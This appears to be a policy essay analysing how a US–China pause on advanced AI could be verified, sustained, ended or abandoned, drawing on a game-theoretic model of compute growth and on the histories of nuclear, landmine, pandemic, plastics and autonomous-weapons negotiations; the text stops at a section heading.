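A cap on training new models would not stop factories from making chips. A government that broke a pause in its third year would have far more compute than one that broke it in the first month, so it could advance faster and leave its rival less time to react. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this growth in compute would affect an agreement between two countries.

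In the model, one country leads and the other follows a few months behind. Both stop making more capable AI but continue their safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to discover this and restart its own work before the follower reaches the level where the leader stopped. Because compute keeps growing, the follower could close the gap faster with every month of the pause, which leaves the leader less time to respond. The countries therefore need more monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of the pause to them.

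### How fast a cheat could catch up

The follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader, which economists call diffusion:

follower's progress per month = own research + δ × gap

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, 10.6 per cent in Gan's example. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, because less remains to copy, so the follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research. If the leader stops, a follower six months behind therefore needs more than six months to catch up. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed *a*, and the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the catch-up time is (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

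Gan's main example also lets the follower's research speed up over time. The follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, figures that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. On those figures, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research. After two years of the pause, the follower's own research would be four times as fast as at the start, and it could catch up in 5.74 months.

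### When monitoring costs too much

Gan gives each government a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A government that breaks out while its rival keeps waiting gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6. The payoffs assume that each government values survival at 1 and control over the outcome at 4, and expects half of that control, worth 2, unless someone breaks out. If both pause, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent and pausing subtracts 0.2, so each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, the risk is 40 per cent and development subtracts 0.8, so each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

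Let *m* be the average number of times per month that monitoring would expose a cheat, and *w* the number of months the rival has to respond. The chance of exposing the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). If that happens, the rival restarts, both countries race, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A government that cares only about its expected payoff will comply if

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

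This means *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*, so halving the time to respond doubles the monitoring needed. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and a pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the time to respond is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
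|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both governments would rather race, which has a payoff of 1.0, than fund enough monitoring to deter cheating.

The agreement could also fail much earlier. If each government expects the other to race, its own best choice is to race too, regardless of what they have signed. Under these assumptions, cooperation is therefore possible until month 18.9 at the latest, but Gan does not predict that it would last that long.

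Deterrence in this model also leaves countries with a large risk. At the start of the pause, monitoring would have only a 32 per cent chance of exposing a cheat in time. That is enough to deter a government that weighs average payoffs, but its rival would still face a 68 per cent chance that any breakout succeeded. Governments that thought their survival was at stake would probably want better odds. Cutting the chance of a successful breakout to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, which at Gan's prices would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth to it.

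### What would move the date

Gan varies the example to see which assumptions matter most.

| Change to the example | Last month when cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months after a breach is found | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
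| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The 31.8-month figure depends on the length of the pause, 36 months in the example. If a cheat started after month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before the cheat could overtake it.

An agreement on safety research extends cooperation by making the pause more valuable. In Gan's simulation, the follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the treaty commits the follower to match that rate, the risk of catastrophe after a 36-month pause falls by about a third. Gan applies the same reduction to the 10 per cent risk in the payoffs, which raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating then becomes less tempting and governments will pay for more monitoring, so they need only 5.44 months to respond. But inspectors would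 have to check that the research was real, which is harder than verifying chips.

There is less time to respond to cheating when the two countries are more alike. A follower that had as much compute as the leader, but was still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for unless monitoring became cheaper. If the countries were also equal in capability, a cheat would be ahead from the first day, and the outcome would depend on how long a lead it needed to win. At Gan's monitoring cost, cooperation is impossible if a six-month lead is enough. Finke estimates that China is about seven months behind the United States, which is close to the lag in Gan's example, but that lag would give the United States less time to respond if China's compute caught up.

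Stronger fear of AI can undermine a pause agreement as well as prolong it. When Gan replaces the mild risks in the payoffs with those from the simulation, a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough to make the threat believable, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4. With much lower risks, the pause is worth too little to justify the monitoring for more than a few days. Gan assumes throughout that a government gains by breaking out if its rival doesn't respond. This excludes governments so afraid of superintelligence that they wouldn't want to build it even if they could get away with it, for which a pause would be an assurance game.

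### How much weight can the numbers bear?

Gan presents the inputs as a scenario, not as estimates, and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The general result is that a secret programme that starts later will take less time to catch up, as long as compute grows at any positive rate and everything else stays the same. But whether the agreement lasts one year or ten depends on numbers that nobody knows.

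Some of the simplifications make the agreement look more durable. The model includes the money and staff needed for monitoring but leaves out the military secrets that inspectors may learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Gan also fixes the follower's time to respond to a breakout by the leader at 12 months. If growing compute shortens that time too, and a 12-month lead is decisive, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

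Other simplifications make the agreement look less durable. The model treats a country as having lost once its rival passes the level of AI at which that country stopped. Yet in Gan's own simulation, a leader that waited out the whole 36 months while the follower cheated would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A breakout is worth as much as the model assumes only if the cheat can use a temporary lead, for example to disable its rival's data centres.

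The model also assumes that a cheat can secretly restart its entire programme. Under a treaty with inspectors in the large data centres, the cheat would have to use hidden chips, and the result depends heavily on how many it could hide.

### Could Plan A last five years?

In the *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035, when AI is near the level of the best human experts, and restart it in 2040. The pause would last five years, and the agreement would have to hold for eleven. The AI Futures Project has superintelligence arriving in 2030 without the deal.

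Five years is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. Even if monitoring cost half as much and the planned pause were longer, Gan's equations would allow only about three years.

Plan A does better if its inspections work. Astral Codex Ten reports the scenario's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which would leave a country that cheated with 1.5 per cent. With compute doubling every six months, 1.5 per cent of a country's compute would take about three years to grow to the original total. Putting this into Gan's equations moves the last date from month 18.9 to about month 55, close to the full five years.

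But Plan A also encourages other countries to catch up with the leader, so the United States and China might be nearly equal by 2035. For equal countries, the same calculation gives about 49 months if a country that cheats needs a 12-month lead to win, and about 33 months if it needs a six-month lead. Six months may be more realistic, because AI at the level of the best human experts could do much of the research itself, and a lead of a few months might matter a great deal.

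These figures assume that the hidden stock grows as fast as the declared one. If inspectors at the factories kept every new chip out of secret sites, a cheat's compute would hardly grow, and the pause in Gan's model would last much longer. The length of a pause may therefore depend more on controlling new chips than on finding the last few old ones, although better algorithms would still help a cheat.

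Kokotajlo worries about the same growth in compute. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says that if the deal collapsed, countries might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would have had without it. Destroying the data centres built under the deal, as Plan A proposes, would slow an open race but would do nothing about a secret programme until somebody found it. In the middle of a crisis, each government would also have to give up the computers its economy had come to rely on.

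Astral Codex Ten's essay concludes that the two countries should finish what they want to do within a decade or two. It expects the deal to collapse eventually, as New START and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did, and training to become so cheap that anyone could hide the necessary hardware. According to the scenario's calculations, a cheat with 1.5 per cent of the compute would need more than a decade to set off runaway AI progress. Gan's equations give earlier dates because they measure something else. A cheat might gain a useful lead, and so a reason to break the agreement, years before it could build superintelligence.

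Scher and colleagues think a halt lasting decades may be necessary. If Gan is right about the effect of growing compute, a halt that long would probably need a limit on how many chips the world makes, as well as rules on how countries use them. That would be a larger sacrifice, because the same chips run the AI that people already use.

### Who decides when the pause is over?

Most supporters of a pause want it to end once AI is safe enough, but they have not agreed on how to tell when it is. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, announces a campaign by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, to prohibit superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable and has public buy-in. Governments could disagree for years about whether those conditions had been met.

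Earlier treaties offer little guidance on how to end an AI pause. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and found that none defines when it has served its purpose and ends. Their exit terms mainly cover a state that wants to leave early. Negotiators could leave an end point out of a treaty on germ weapons or CFCs because nobody was waiting to start making them again. AI companies would be waiting to resume development, and billions of dollars would depend on the date.

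The simplest solution is a fixed term, after which the parties vote on whether to extend it. The end date would be clear to everyone, but reaching it would not show that the danger had passed. Finke points out that companies would spend the last months preparing to race, and that anyone with an interest in the outcome would know exactly when to lobby.

Gan's model suggests that a short fixed term helps a pause hold, because late in the pause a cheat no longer has time to overtake the leader before the scheduled restart. In the main example, a pause of just under 26 months would never reach the stage at which cooperation breaks down. Renewing the pause would not postpone that stage, because compute would have been growing all along. A 24-month pause reduces the simulated risk of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent, assuming that the first country to reach the highest level somehow also ends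 the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk falls only from 99 to 79 per cent.

The parties could instead ask a council of experts to judge when it was safe to continue. Finke thinks such tests of progress would track the danger best, but governments might resent handing over the decision, and the experts would need something to measure. Finke describes an AI system that paid testers attacked for 3,000 hours, during which no single tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A council that had relied on the first result would have thought the system safer than it was.

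A treaty could also require a period without serious AI accidents before its restrictions are relaxed. But someone who wanted the pause to continue could deliberately cause an accident, and a good record with today's models would not show that much stronger ones were safe.

Finke recommends limits that last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the pause by two years or let it end. This allows governments to start before they know what safe AI would look like, but a government that wants to race could block the conditions, refuse the extension and wait for the limits to lapse. Under a treaty with no end date, a government that benefited from the pause, perhaps because it was ahead, could refuse to relax the limits even after AI had become safe.

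### Leaving early

Governments are more willing to sign a treaty if they can leave it, but less willing if their partners can leave suddenly. A notice period is a compromise that lets a state leave after warning the others. When a treaty allows withdrawal without specifying a notice period, the Vienna Convention sets it at twelve months. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) cites research by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos in which more than half of the treaties sampled differ from that default.

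Long notice periods should be more useful when states can free-ride, because states then have more reason to fear that others will leave. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found among 86 agreements that notice periods tended to be longer where states had more to gain by breaking their promises. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, took the idea from that paper and tested it on 619 environmental treaties and the states that signed them, mainly between 2004 and 2014. States were more likely to sign treaties with relatively long notice periods, though few treaties had them. States also preferred the kind of withdrawal clause they had accepted before, perhaps because the same officials advise on successive treaties.

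This is some evidence that a slow exit attracts members, but it comes from treaties with at least three parties, where the others can carry on after one leaves. A pause between the United States and China would end as soon as either left. Both governments would also study its withdrawal clause far more closely than officials study a routine clause in a fisheries agreement.

Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawing from an AI agreement, which is shorter than most of the periods in Koremenos and Nau's sample. The short period is meant for the case where a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to compete with the members. Building a frontier data centre has so far taken at least about four months, so members could leave the agreement and resume development before the newcomer was ready. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would include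 no right of withdrawal.

Four months' notice would give the remaining party little time to change the other's mind, but even a short period can help. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the NPT and reversed its decision before the notice period ended, although it left ten years later. A longer delay can outlast the government that wants to leave. The Paris Agreement allowed no one to give notice in its first three years and then required another year's wait. President Trump announced the American withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election, and the United States rejoined 107 days later. But the delay did not make Trump's administration carry out its predecessor's climate policies. An AI pause would need compliance throughout the notice period, so inspectors would have to stay at the data centres until the last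 day.

A government that wants to leave could also cheat instead of giving notice. In Gan's model, a government caught cheating by its rival ends up in the same race, with the same payoff, as if it had never made an agreement. If it isn't caught, it gets much more. A government that had decided to race would therefore do better to start secretly than to announce its departure, unless cheating carried some further penalty that lawful withdrawal did not. The MIRI draft requires a departing state to give up its large chip clusters first. That would discourage a government from leaving on a whim, but it would give one determined to race a strong reason never to give notice.

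## Does opening negotiations lead to a binding treaty?

Withdrawal and cheating become problems only after states sign a treaty, and no government looks ready to sign one that pauses AI. Many supporters therefore ask governments just to start negotiating, and expect the talks to create some of the political will that a treaty would need.

### The case for starting now

Sceptics often object that nobody knows what an AI treaty would say, including which chips it would cover, where the limits would lie and who would decide that a system was safe. Supporters reply that governments usually settle such details during negotiations. When two countries open trade talks, they may agree only that they want more trade. Each has industries to protect and concessions it will refuse to make, and neither knows exactly what the other's are until they negotiate. Officials write the detailed rules late in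 the process. On this view, it is too early to claim that China or the United States would never accept a pause, because neither has had to say what it would want in return.

Supporters also think a shared goal matters more than a draft text. American and Soviet leaders both wanted to avoid a nuclear war. They never agreed on a master plan, but they signed a series of treaties on testing, proliferation and missiles. If governments agreed that nobody should build superintelligence until it was safe, they could work out the limits in the same piecemeal way and revise them later.

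Talks might build momentum in several ways. Each government learns what the other will accept and what it wants in return. Scientists from both sides can establish facts that both governments trust, and they often stay in touch between rounds. Campaigners and legislators at home get something to organise around. Once a leader has publicly committed to talks, walking out is also politically damaging. Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties have their largest measured effects when they are signed, which is consistent with this account but has other possible explanations.

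The argument about shared goals supports a weaker claim than the argument about momentum does. It gives a good reason not to wait for a finished text. But if talks succeed because governments already share a goal, opening talks won't help governments that don't share one. Claiming to share a goal isn't enough either. The Baruch Plan failed even though the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish atomic weapons.

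### How talks can stall or do harm

Reluctant governments can use consensus rules to weaken a text, as Poirier and Hoffman noted, and some may not want an agreement at all. In *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), the American strategist Fred Iklé pointed out that governments often negotiate for "side-effects" that don't depend on reaching an agreement. They may want to gather intelligence, make propaganda, impress a third country or delay something they like less. A government with these motives may benefit most if the talks continue without producing an agreement.

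The talks on armies in central Europe, which NATO and the Soviet Union's allies opened in Vienna in 1973, had side effects of this kind. Senator Mike Mansfield wanted to bring many American soldiers home from Europe, and the Nixon administration could tell Congress that withdrawing them unilaterally would give up a bargaining chip. The soldiers stayed, and the talks ended in 1989 without a treaty.

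Negotiations can also make the problem worse before any limit takes effect. The economists Julien Beccherle and Jean Tirole (2011), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, studied countries that expect to bargain over emissions later. A country that enters negotiations with high emissions has a stronger bargaining position, so the prospect of a deal gives countries a reason to pollute more in the meantime.

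In a simple example, two countries get 4 each if they never limit their arsenals, and a limit would be worth 20 to them in total. If they split the gain from a deal equally, each gets its 4 plus half of the remaining 12, or 10. Before the talks, either country can spend 1.2 on more weapons, which raises its own payoff without a deal by 1 and reduces its rival's by 3.

If nobody had proposed talks, neither country would buy the weapons, because they cost 1.2 and bring a gain of only 1. But if one country buys them before a successful negotiation, it can fall back on 5 and its rival on only 1. It then gets 5 plus half of the remaining 14, which is 12, or 10.8 after subtracting the cost of the weapons. Its rival has the same incentive. If both buy weapons, the advantages cancel out and both have wasted their money.

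| | Each country gets if talks succeed | Each country gets if talks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds up | 10 | 4 |
| Both build up | 8.8 | 0.8 |

With these numbers, both countries build up if they think the talks have more than a 20 per cent chance of success. Once they build up, the talks leave them better off on average only if the chance is above 40 per cent. At 30 per cent, each country would get an average of 3.2, compared with 4 if nobody had suggested negotiating.

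A government that expected a cap on training compute could likewise hurry to buy chips. The extra harm might be small, since AI companies already buy chips about as fast as factories can make them. Negotiators can weaken the incentive to rush by basing limits on a date before the talks. The Montreal Protocol froze CFC use at 1986 levels, so a country gained nothing by using more CFCs during the final negotiations. This would work less well for AI, because a company that rushed to train a better model before the cap would still have the model afterward.

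### Five years to half a test ban

The nuclear test-ban talks are evidence for nearly all of these mechanisms, good and bad. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and people in many countries began to demand an end to testing. In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that about 180 monitoring stations could detect nuclear explosions down to 5 kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to open negotiations on 31 October and to suspend American tests for a year from that date.

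All three nuclear powers hurried to test before the suspension. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the final seven weeks before the suspension. It conducted 77 tests in 1958, up from 32 in 1957, and the Soviet Union conducted 34, up from 16. The Soviet Union held its last two in the first days of November, after the talks had opened.

After talks on a test ban began, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing nuclear weapons for 34 months, without a treaty or inspections. This is strong evidence for the claim that opening negotiations creates momentum. The talks gave all three governments a reason to hold back, and each knew that the first to test would be blamed for ending the talks.

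The talks went badly. In January 1959 the Americans presented data from their latest underground tests, which suggested that small explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists in Geneva had thought. The American physicist Albert Latter then calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Joint research had helped start the negotiations, but these findings gave the two sides more to argue about. The United States wanted more on-site inspections to deal with the uncertainty, while the Soviet Union regarded inspections as spying.

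On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It held more than fifty tests by early November, and must have spent months preparing them while its diplomats were still negotiating. In late October the UN General Assembly voted 87 to 11 to ask the Soviet Union not to explode a planned 50-megaton bomb. The Soviet Union exploded it three days later. Resuming tests did harm the Soviet Union politically, but its leaders were willing to accept that.

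The breakthrough in the nuclear test ban talks followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which frightened both the American and Soviet governments. They still couldn't agree on inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States, which had once asked for twenty, wanted seven. In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and banned the rest, which each country could detect from outside the other's territory. The negotiations in Moscow took only ten days because the Western governments had proposed a similar treaty the previous August. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force in October 1963.

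The Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. France and China did not sign, and both tested in the atmosphere after the treaty, China until 1980.

Serious negotiations on a ban that would also cover underground tests began in 1994. By then, seismologists from many countries had worked together on a monitoring network for almost twenty years, and the negotiators based their plans on that work. France and China again tested before the treaty was finished, France six times between September 1995 and January 1996 and China for the last time in July 1996. India blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, so supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by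 158 votes to 3 that September.

Thirty years later, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states. Eight of them, including the United States, China and India, have never ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Yet from 1999 to 2025, North Korea was the only country confirmed to have tested a nuclear weapon. The treaty probably helped, since a government that tested would have broken a widely accepted rule. The older nuclear powers also had less to lose by stopping, because they had learned enough from some two thousand tests to maintain their weapons with computer simulations.

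### Leaving out the objectors

Supporters of a treaty can move much faster if they don't need every country to agree. In May 1996, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on particularly cruel weapons, agreed on only modest limits on landmines. They needed consensus, and several military powers opposed a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa and sign one by the end of 1997. They negotiated the text in Oslo in under three weeks, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States stayed out after failing to get an exception for the mines in Korea. In December 1997, 122 countries signed.

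The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of charities and other groups, helped create this momentum. It had pressed governments since 1992 and won the Nobel Peace Prize while the treaty was being prepared for signature. Countries that joined the treaty have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty may also have influenced countries that didn't join, since legal trade in these mines almost ceased and the United States largely stopped using its own.

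The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and together they hold most of the remaining stockpiles of antipersonnel mines. Russia has laid mines across large areas of Ukraine since 2022. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. They saw Russia as their most dangerous neighbour and no longer wanted to go without a weapon it was using.

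The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons followed the same method. Non-nuclear states negotiated it in a few weeks of meetings between March and July 2017, while every nuclear-armed state stayed away. It entered into force in January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. At the parties' first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the remaining countries to ratify the treaty, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

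*Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026) reports that the parties adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed to set up a system to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but postponed a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration, they rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (Jiji Press, 2026). They could easily agree on that because no party relied on nuclear weapons of its own. They also used the declaration to express alarm that nuclear-armed states were modernising their arsenals.

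Supporters of the nuclear prohibition treaty hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful to own, as the landmine treaty did to some extent for mines. Even if they are right, a similar AI treaty that the United States and China didn't join would have to rely on shame, and would probably have to work quickly. Other countries could add pressure by refusing to host data centres or sell chip-making machines, but only a few, such as the Netherlands, have anything those two countries can't easily do without.

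### Three unfinished negotiations

Negotiations on the pandemic agreement began under unusually favourable conditions, because the negotiators were living through the kind of disaster they wanted to prevent. In March 2021, 25 heads of government and international agencies called for a treaty, and that December all 194 members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate one. *Navigating Hurdles* (Sheerah, Alzaaqi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the talks then ran into disputes over money, sovereignty, enforcement and the sharing of vaccines. The first draft would have given the WHO 20 per cent of pandemic products such as vaccines, with half of that share free.

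WHO members adopted the pandemic agreement on 20 May 2025, after the United States had moved to leave the organisation. The WHO describes the agreement as legally binding. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* (Deol, Hannon and colleagues, 2025) notes that negotiators replaced the word "compliance" with "monitoring implementation". The agreement requires only periodic reports, and a later conference of the parties will decide how to check them.

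Negotiators also left the hardest issue to an annex. Poorer countries want a guaranteed share of vaccines and medicines in return for the virus samples and genetic data they supply, while richer countries with large drug companies want quick access to the samples without heavy obligations. No country can sign the agreement until WHO members adopt the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

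The annex was due in May 2026. Members now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that after the September talks, some delegations saw no reason to hurry because so much was at stake. That month, one of the agreement's architects warned that the process could lose momentum if it was delayed, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). The mood had improved by mid-November, when Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

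Governments all wanted to avoid another Covid-19, though people who think shared goals produce treaties tend to blame this failure on the lack of one. The agreement covers many subjects, and governments wanted different things from it. They disagreed about who would pay, who would get scarce vaccines first and who could tell whom what to do. Governments that agreed to keep AI under human control could similarly disagree over who would stay ahead and who would share in the benefits.

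Talks on a plastics treaty began in 2022 with a two-year timetable (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026). The rounds meant to finish the treaty, in Busan in 2024 and Geneva in 2025, both ended without agreement (Jendrischik, *Plastikabkommen*, 2026). Around 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth in plastic production. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers reject any limit on production and would rather improve waste handling. Governments have never settled whether they may vote when they can't reach consensus, so a minority can block agreement.

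This year Julio Cordano, who chairs the plastics treaty talks, drafted possible treaty articles to break the deadlock. His paper includes wording that would exclude plastic production from the treaty, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. One environmental lawyer said it "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list". Cordano replied that everybody has to be able to accept the final treaty. Negotiators will meet again in Nairobi in March 2027, and Cordano thinks they could reach a deal there.

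The talks have had some of the effects that supporters of negotiation predict. A campaigner quoted by KSL says the number of countries demanding action on production and toxic chemicals has been growing. But these countries have not persuaded the ones whose support they need, and the new options under discussion are weaker.

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They meet under the same 128-party convention whose members failed to agree on a landmine ban in 1996. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement. By the middle of the November 2026 review conference, 98 states supported one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

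ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no promise that it would be binding. Seven countries had proposed opening formal negotiations. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) says Russia blocked them, and activists also blamed the United States. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that it could be viewed positively or negatively.

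Consensus can't be the whole explanation, because the same convention quickly produced the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Few armies badly wanted those lasers, but the leading ones want autonomous weapons. The talks may also have done some harm. As long as they continue, governments that favour a ban have a reason not to follow Canada's example by negotiating one elsewhere, and governments developing the weapons can cite the talks as evidence that they take the problem seriously. Activists say drones that can strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet on a large scale.

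### The talks that nobody counts

| Negotiation | Start | Position in December 2026 | Main absentees or objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | 1958 | In force since 1963 | France and China |
| Comprehensive test ban | 1994 | Adopted in 1996, not in force | Nine of the 44 states it needs |
| Landmines | 1996 | In force since 1999 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| Nuclear prohibition | 2017 | In force since 2021 | Every nuclear-armed state |
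| Pandemic agreement | 2021 | Adopted in 2025, not open for signature | United States |
| Plastics | 2022 | No agreed text | United States and oil producers, on production limits |
| Autonomous weapons | 2014 | Talks extended to 2028 | Russia and the United States |

Three of these seven negotiations have produced a treaty in force, and of those, only the partial test ban bound the countries that had most of the weapons. The seven cases are listed because they are well known or recent, so they are no basis for estimating how often talks succeed.

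Nobody seems to have counted how many negotiations end in a treaty. Governments register concluded treaties with the United Nations, but they have no duty to register failed talks, which often have no clear end. Suppose governments open 100 negotiations, of which 30 produce a treaty after three years and 70 lapse after ten. Someone who studied only the treaties would conclude that negotiations take three years and always succeed.

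Many negotiations open without producing a treaty. The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in 1932 with about sixty states and broke up after Germany walked out the following year. The Conference on Disarmament agreed in 1995 to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs, but more than thirty years later those negotiations have barely begun. The Conference has not completed any treaty since the nuclear test ban treaty.

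The figures on timing have the same bias, since they mostly come from talks that succeeded. Christoph Moser and Andrew Rose examined 88 regional trade agreements in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012) and found that negotiations with more countries tended to take longer. This is mildly encouraging for a pause agreed between two countries, though trade partners are rarely military rivals.

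The WHO's tobacco convention entered into force in 2005, twelve years after two academics first proposed it. McHardy (2021) describes this as record time in *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. An AI pause treaty that took twelve years from today would enter into force in 2038, eight years after superintelligence arrives in the AI Futures Project's no-deal scenario. Talks between two governments can go faster. Those in Moscow took ten days, but they followed five years of argument.

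McHardy also suggests that the tobacco treaty made other industries more determined to resist regulation, and that they learned from it how to do so. Talks can mobilise opponents as well as supporters. AI companies have far more money than most campaigners, and serious negotiations on a pause would give them a strong reason to spend it on opposing one.

Some talks that look like failures may have helped later ones succeed. In 1989, just after the Vienna talks on armies had ended without a treaty, NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened new talks on tanks, artillery and aircraft. They signed a treaty after only twenty months, and its parties later destroyed tens of thousands of weapons. Many of the officials already knew each other and the subject. But the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had also announced in December 1988 that he would cut his forces by half a million men. The fifteen years of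 talks in Vienna had not produced that decision, though they probably shortened the time needed to turn it into a treaty.

### Talking without signing

Some sceptics of a treaty still favour talks. The R Street Institute wants the United States and China to discuss AI continuously, set up crisis channels and develop voluntary norms, with engineers and scientists joining the diplomats. It warns that productive dialogues "can drift into binding constraints", which a cheat could exploit. Its model is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which it says was valuable for communicating in a crisis rather than for producing treaties.

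Talks that aren't meant to produce a limit avoid some of the dangers described above. Nobody has a reason to stockpile chips if no cap is planned, and officials can speak more frankly about accidents if the other side won't use what they say in bargaining. Governments can also reach a modest understanding soon, while a treaty may take years.

But the hotline is an awkward example for the R Street Institute. American and Soviet delegates signed a written agreement to create it on 20 June 1963 in Geneva, at the conference where their governments were also discussing a test ban. The two governments signed the test-ban treaty less than seven weeks later. The Cuban missile crisis did much to bring about both agreements, and the two efforts probably helped each other.

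The fear that talks will draw a government into a binding treaty assumes that negotiations build momentum toward one, but the record suggests that governments seldom accept limits they oppose. After twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons, neither Russia nor the United States has agreed to a treaty on them. A government that wants only a hotline should usually be able to agree to that and nothing more.

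Supporters of a pause have good reason to want more than a voluntary norm. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests was a voluntary norm between rivals, and it lasted until one of them had prepared its next series. A similar understanding on AI could end when a government announces a much stronger model that it has spent months training in secret. A signed treaty would not rule this out either, but it could provide for inspectors and require governments to give notice.

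### When talks have moved states

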